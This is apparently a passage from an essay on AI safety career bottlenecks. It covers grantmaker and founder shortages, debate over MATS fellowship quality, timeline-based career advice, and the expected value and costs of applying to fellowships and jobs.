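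Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. If Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, he said, that money usually sits in an account for another year. Coefficient wants to attract applicants and is 80,000 Hours' main funder, so both have reasons to stress the shortage of grantmakers. Still, his explanation matches what Cotra said in 2023, when Open Philanthropy was explaining why it funded so little.

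Part of the shortage of grantmakers may come from funders' own standards, as with research supervisors. 80,000 Hours says that even entry-level grantmaking jobs are hard to get because funders trust few people with millions of dollars. Yet Żurek quotes Hazell, who says Coefficient gave him his first full-time AI safety job after graduate school, and another Coefficient grantmaker, who says even junior grantmakers can help shape its technical strategy. If they are right, funders could expand without taking many senior people away from research. Hiring junior grantmakers may be riskier in policy, where critics have questioned whether grantmakers with little practical experience can judge advocacy work.

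Assessors who are short of time tend to rely on people they already trust. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, has run a grant programme with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. According to its *Grantmaking* page, it considered only researchers nominated by established experts because it had little capacity to evaluate others. An unknown junior researcher faces the same obstacle there as with employers who want references from people they know.

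Some funders now look more widely for people to fund. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* publicly invites founders to start ambitious safety initiatives, a clear change from Open Philanthropy's caution in 2023. Regranting, in which a funder gives individuals a budget to distribute as they see fit, can also reach people early. *Regranting in 2026* describes one regrantor who paid a researcher for five weeks to study AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. A year later the researcher founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. This is a success story from an article promoting regranting, so it doesn't show how often such grants work.

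New donors could also fund work that Coefficient can't. Żurek thinks Coefficient probably supplies well over half of the field's philanthropic money, and says it avoids whole groups of projects. Coefficient says Good Ventures, its main donor, sometimes turns down grants that Coefficient considers outstanding.

But the new wealth could shrink before it pays for many salaries. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would personally have guessed higher. A fall of that size would cut the Anthropic founders' pledge from $112 billion to about $22 billion. Chen suspects that other major safety donors also have much of their wealth tied to AI. Another respondent suggested that donations might matter less after a crash,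 presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. Even so, juniors whose employers had hired them in expectation of donations could lose their jobs. Employers can protect staff by building up reserves before hiring, but then each donation creates fewer jobs at the start.

Even if the money lasts, it will create places soonest where a capable supervisor has no funded team. Some of the good mentors whom MATS turned away may be in that position.

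### Founders, growth and quality

Kidd believes that a lack of strong founders, grantmakers and people who build up the field holds back its growth and has made its programmes and jobs so selective. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he argues that potential founders do research or leave the field because researchers and prolific writers get more respect than people who start organisations. One commenter added that a new employee usually contributes only the difference between themselves and the next-best candidate, whereas an organisation and all its jobs might never have existed without its founder.

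Kidd runs such an organisation and acknowledged both the conflict of interest and the thin evidence for many of his claims. He wrote about making the field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. Its workforce was growing 1.25 times a year by his own figures, which would already make it

1.25^8 ≈ 6 times larger.

Tenfold growth would require an annual growth factor of about 1.33, a fairly small increase in pace, while hundredfold growth would require 1.78. The case for a severe shortage of founders therefore depends on wanting growth well above his lower target.

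Żurek looked for solid evidence that the field has too few founders and found none. She guesses that a few tens of organisations start each year and that perhaps only a few have much impact. She knows of no incubator that has published evidence of a shortage of promising founders, and she thinks there might be enough promising founders but too little support for them.

Fast growth might also lower the quality of the people entering the field. Kidd wrote that MATS had raised its bar with every cohort for four years. A commenter who hires for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, replied that the median participant had obviously been getting worse for several cohorts. The commenter said that by the end of a recent programme, half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival.

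Kidd rejected that claim and cited rising mentor ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test, though he had no charts ready to share. He also cited the falling acceptance rate. The critic answered that this doesn't show better selection, because a more prestigious programme also attracts more people who are good at appearing to meet its criteria. The critic suspected that mentor ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted machine-learning skill above all. Kidd largely agreed but saw this as a strength.

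So Kidd and the critic were mostly judging different things. Kidd's figures cover how well participants carry out research and find jobs, while the critic cared about whether they understand the danger and can judge which work would reduce it. Participants can improve on Kidd's measures while their understanding and judgment get worse. Neither side published a consistent measure of these qualities, although MATS could easily get one by asking every new cohort the same questions about AI risk.

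A participant in both the fourth and eighth MATS cohorts said the fourth had more very impressive people but also more very incompetent ones, and that average quality had perhaps fallen slightly by the eighth. Some members of the eighth had apparently never thought much about whether AI could destroy humanity, but most were very concerned. This participant guessed that MATS needed to select on something besides academic record, coding and machine-learning experience. One explanation elsewhere in the replies was that the early cohorts drew on people who had followed AI safety for years, and they had already taken part by the time the programme grew.

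How much this matters depends on whether newcomers join existing teams or start new organisations. An Iterator on an established team can run useful experiments while a senior colleague decides which ones are worth running, but a founder has to decide that alone, often with little feedback. If the critic is right about the trend, larger fellowships will produce plenty of people for existing teams to hire, but a smaller share of fellows will be ready to start the organisations Kidd and Hobbhahn want.

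## Whether juniors should be urged to start direct work now

Career advisers have to advise people now, without waiting for founders and funders to create more places. They must say whether to look for direct work, meaning a job or funded project in AI safety, or to spend some years studying or working elsewhere first.

### The case for urgency

A student who plans a five-year doctorate followed by a few years of ordinary research may not be ready until after companies and governments have made the most important decisions about AI. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours asked readers to consider trying to have an impact sooner, whatever cause they work on. It added that not everyone who wants a high-impact career should work on AI.

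In *Benjamin Todd 谈论为什么我们需要更新职业规划建议*, a podcast interview recorded in May 2026, the 80,000 Hours co-founder said forecasters whose records he respected had told him there was a 10% chance that AI would begin automating AI research during 2026. He also cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. In the fastest of Todd's three scenarios, AI able to do most jobs follows by about 2030. In the second, automated research arrives in the early 2030s, and in the third, progress stalls for decades. Some people argue for acting as if the fastest scenario were true, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person's help would count for more. If they are wrong, they can usually still change plans.

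Todd also gave the opposing argument, that a student who has just started college can do little by 2029, whereas somebody who has spent ten years rising through government might be 10 or even 100 times more useful. He concluded that most people should plan for a date somewhat later than the fastest scenario, and that people with established careers can focus on the fastest one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a student could do 1 unit of good by starting now, or 10 units by building a career elsewhere and starting in ten years. Let *p* be the chance that ten years from now is still early enough. Waiting is then worth 10*p*, so it is better if *p* is above 10%. If work counts five times as much when ten years would be too late, starting now is worth 5(1 − *p*) + *p*, and waiting is better only if *p* is above about 36%. The early starter would also learn on the job. If that person could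 do 5 units of good after ten years, starting now would be worth 5 in either scenario, and waiting would be better only if *p* were above 50%.

Whether juniors should start direct work now depends a lot on how quickly people learn by doing it. In *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* (2023), Kidd worried that many newcomers adopted short timelines and immediately dropped everything, without the skills to make much difference in the time they thought was left. He suggested considering three possible arrival dates for AI that matches human abilities, 2027, 2032 and 2042, and writing down the probability of each, the best plan for it, and how much good that plan would do. The person then follows the plan with the highest probability-weighted value, perhaps borrowing parts of the others.

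One commenter replied that people overestimate how long they need to prepare. A few people had done useful work in their first year, though they generally had a background in machine learning. Several respected senior researchers had only a few years' experience. Another commenter pointed out that people learn more about their own abilities from some plans than from others. An internship or a short project is therefore worth trying early, even for somebody who expects to do a doctorate.

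Kidd's first date is now only a year away, but the method also works with later dates. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note labelled as rough, also weighs the probability of each scenario separately from how much good a person could do in it. The philosopher Toby Ord told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in 2026 that his median date for transformative AI was 2038, though he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. He wanted governments to prepare for AI arriving early while also building institutions that take years to establish. He warned that uncertainty doesn't entitle anyone to pick the most convenient timeline.

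### What one more applicant adds

For most juniors, starting now really means applying now. If the number of places is fixed, one more applicant mostly changes who gets them. The expected gain to the field is

chance of selection × difference in output from the person displaced.

MATS made offers to 5.7% of applicants in its summer 2026 round. If a new applicant would produce 10% more than the person they displace, the expected gain from applying is 0.057 × 0.10 = 0.0057, or about 0.6% of one researcher's output. The displaced person may take a place elsewhere and displace a third, so the 10% should be the gap between the new applicant and whoever ends up without any place, minus whatever good that last person does instead.

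An average also hides big differences between applicants. Someone with a 40% chance of getting in who would do 30% better than whoever they'd replace adds 12% of a researcher in expectation, while many others have almost no chance and add almost nothing. Pivotal tells people who want a research or policy career in AI safety that they should probably apply, and that its low acceptance rate shouldn't weigh heavily in the decision. That advice is sensible for someone who doesn't know which group they belong to and can find out in a few hours by applying.

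An adviser with a large audience has to consider everyone who follows the advice. Suppose MATS's 2,203 applicants doubled, with the newcomers as good on average as the rest, and the number of offers stayed at 126. If ability follows a bell curve and selection were perfect, the average successful applicant would be 0.28 standard deviations better. If selection scores had a correlation of 0.5 with later performance, the improvement would be 0.14. If an improvement of one standard deviation raised a fellow's output by 40%, the cohort would gain the equivalent of about seven fellows. That is 0.3% of a fellow per additional applicant, the same order of magnitude as before. At four hours per application, the newcomers would spend about 8,800 hours applying, as much working time as 22 ten-week fellowships. That time could still be well spent if better fellows went on to do better work for decades,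 but people with short AI timelines can't count on having that long.

The calculation changes if a place would otherwise stay empty, because the person who fills it adds their full output instead of a tenth of it. With the same 5.7% chance, the expected gain is 5.7% of a researcher. If one place in ten would otherwise be empty, an average applicant adds

0.057 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 1.1%.

Żurek reports in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that many fellowships tend to accept fewer people than they have room for. This is based on her own research, which she had not yet published, and she doesn't say how many places went unfilled. She identified roughly 15 to 20 governance fellowships. At least a few had spare room despite plenty of applications, and she suggests that they may struggle to find people who meet their basic requirements.

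If she is right about the reason, a strong applicant is worth much more than the fixed-place calculation implies, but more weak applicants would not fill the empty places. Poor selection could also explain why places are empty. Żurek notes that reviewers have little time for each application, and that even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with job performance. If so, the programmes may already have rejected people who could have filled the places, and more applications would leave reviewers even less time for each. Even if an applicant fills an empty fellowship place, there may be no job for them afterwards.

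Even when a job is filled, the extra researcher adds less than the field's average achievement per researcher. A commenter under *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* argued that having 500 researchers instead of 1,000 would probably reduce the chance of averting disaster by far less than half. If that chance were proportional to the square root of the number of researchers, the next researcher would add half as much as the average one.

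### What 80,000 Hours' advisers reply

Advisers at 80,000 Hours have accepted part of this criticism. They agreed that the mentor shortage makes it less valuable for one more person to try to enter technical AI safety, but thought people who suit the work should often still try. They said the shortage was much milder for people who come through academia or software engineering instead of fellowships, and for people in governance. They also said the skills remain useful if no safety job appears. Someone who has learned machine learning can advise policymakers, specialise in information security, or take a well-paid job and donate.

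The academic and engineering routes suit people who would need little supervision. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* says strong software engineers could apply for empirical research posts immediately, even without a machine-learning background. It also says that people who could get into one of the ten best machine-learning doctorates would be on track to lead research. Those who do will add to the supply of supervisors. But a doctorate takes years, so this advice is hard to reconcile with the view that only the next three years matter. It fits better with Todd's suggestion to plan for a somewhat later date.

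Governance work can be quicker to enter. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* describes an engineer who found an AI policy job three months after leaving software, having expected to need several years to become employable. The engineer thought the switch was fairly easy for people who show initiative and accept some trade-offs, but warned that the story might not apply to anybody else. Żurek lists obstacles that initiative can't remove. Many governance jobs are in Washington or Brussels, and some require citizenship, a security clearance or a law or policy degree. She also found almost no current public information on what governance organisations need. MATS's policy track had a lower offer rate than its empirical track, so governance fellowships, at least, don't seem to be an easy way to avoid the competition.

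The claim that the skills keep their value is the strongest part of the reply, because it applies to the majority who don't get into the field. The claim is weaker for beginners than it used to be, since fewer young people are now employed in the occupations most exposed to AI. A junior who leaves a secure engineering job to study full-time for safety applications may have trouble returning to engineering.

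### Operations, management and mid-career applicants

Advisers also suggest work other than research. Todd said organisations report shortages in communications, policy and operations, which includes management, recruitment and accounting. He thought people could move into such jobs in a couple of months. *Benjamin Todd on why we’re updating our career advice* (Qureshi, 2026) lists Todd's steps: read the essentials and take a short course, choose a path, ask people at target organisations what would make a good candidate, apply widely, and produce a piece of work to show employers.

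Clay argued that the field's training makes this harder than it should be. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships. Only three were for people outside research, and none of those accepted more than 2% of applicants. People therefore enter through research programmes and later run organisations or do policy work, which may be only their second-best skill. He imagined two candidates for a senior management job: a MATS alumnus who had become a research manager, and an experienced manager with a business degree who had moved into AI safety mid-career. Clay thought many employers would see the MATS alumnus as more committed to the mission, even though a research fellowship is a normal step in a research career.

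A manager who had done a lot of hiring in the field replied that, given only those two, the MATS alumnus would be the better choice for a different reason. The manager had trained technical people to be adequate managers, but couldn't teach a career manager enough technical judgement to set research priorities. A former civil servant agreed, and described teaching mathematics to non-technical staff at one organisation, all of whom dropped out. Clay said the manager's reply had changed his mind.

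The reply is convincing for people who manage researchers, but it has little bearing on finance, recruitment or communications. The same manager also conceded part of Clay's point. Of four good hires who had looked less committed on paper than either imaginary candidate, two or three might have failed the first screen if the reviewer hadn't happened to understand what made them stand out.

People who follow the advice to aim at other roles face plenty of competition. Marais (2026), in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, describes six months of redesigning websites for two AI safety organisations as a volunteer, while doing paid commercial work to get by. Two career advisory services and people at a conference had said that the field needed these skills. By June, Marais had some promising leads but no contract. A commenter said people should stop calling generalists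 a bottleneck if they have to work unpaid for months to get a job, and should at least say that the shortage is of highly skilled generalists. A hiring manager in the same discussion found that hard to put in an advertisement, because "senior" deters talented young people and "highly skilled" mostly selects for self-confidence. Asking trusted contacts for names works, but it only reaches people already within the manager's circle.

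Experience doesn't reliably get people hired either. In interviews from 2026, 18 professionals trying to enter the field, with about 15 years' experience on average, and 7 organisation leaders or talent practitioners described the hiring process. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. One candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months, including eight hours of work tests and a work trial. Posts stayed open for months, and some employers openly preferred leaving them empty to risking a bad hire. Yet one hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 people per round who looked qualified to advance immediately.

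Most of the 18 came forward after an earlier article on hiring problems, so frustrated applicants are probably overrepresented. Employers also had reasons for caution. One found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while somebody with a less obvious background excelled. Żurek similarly says that employers filling senior operations posts mostly find committed juniors or experienced people with little commitment to the mission. Somebody with both could therefore be extremely valuable, but a recent graduate who gives up on research to apply for operations jobs will again be competing with many other applicants.

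### What rejection costs

Time is the easiest burden of applying to measure, although only a few people have recorded it. The applicant who spent 22 hours on an unsuccessful MATS application logged about 60 hours across seven programmes and received three offers. If the 670 people who applied for the special-projects post had spent four hours each, they would have spent 2,680 hours in total, while an employer who gave each application five minutes would have spent about 56 hours.

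The financial cost is known only from individual accounts. At least three of the people interviewed in 2026 had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. A commenter under Marais's post said a mentor was leaving the field because they had family obligations and needed an income. The commenter wondered whether the field was selecting people who could afford long periods of uncertainty. Keeping a paid job while applying avoids much of this cost, though it leaves less time for unpaid projects.

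Discouragement is harder to measure. Seven of the professionals interviewed had reached a point where continuing seemed unsustainable. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* warns that rejection can drive people out of AI safety, but nobody has published what share leave or how many of them would have done good work. The same paper reviews rejection letters from more than 20 organisations and finds that many send everyone the same letter, so applicants who narrowly missed a place can't tell that they were close. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, uses seven versions for different reasons for rejection. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* proposes that fellowships write recommendation letters for strong candidates they turn down, which would also save other programmes from assessing the same people again. A clear answer helps weaker candidates too,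 since those who learn early that they are far from the standard can stop after one round of applications instead of five.

The most serious risk is that people who find no safety job will help build more capable AI instead. A commenter under Marais's post had seen people worry that MATS gives talented researchers the skills to work for a company such as xAI after their fellowship. So far, only isolated cases support this fear, such as the workshop participant who went to work on OpenAI's models. It applies more to trained fellows who can't find a job than to people rejected at the first form, who gain few new skills from applying.
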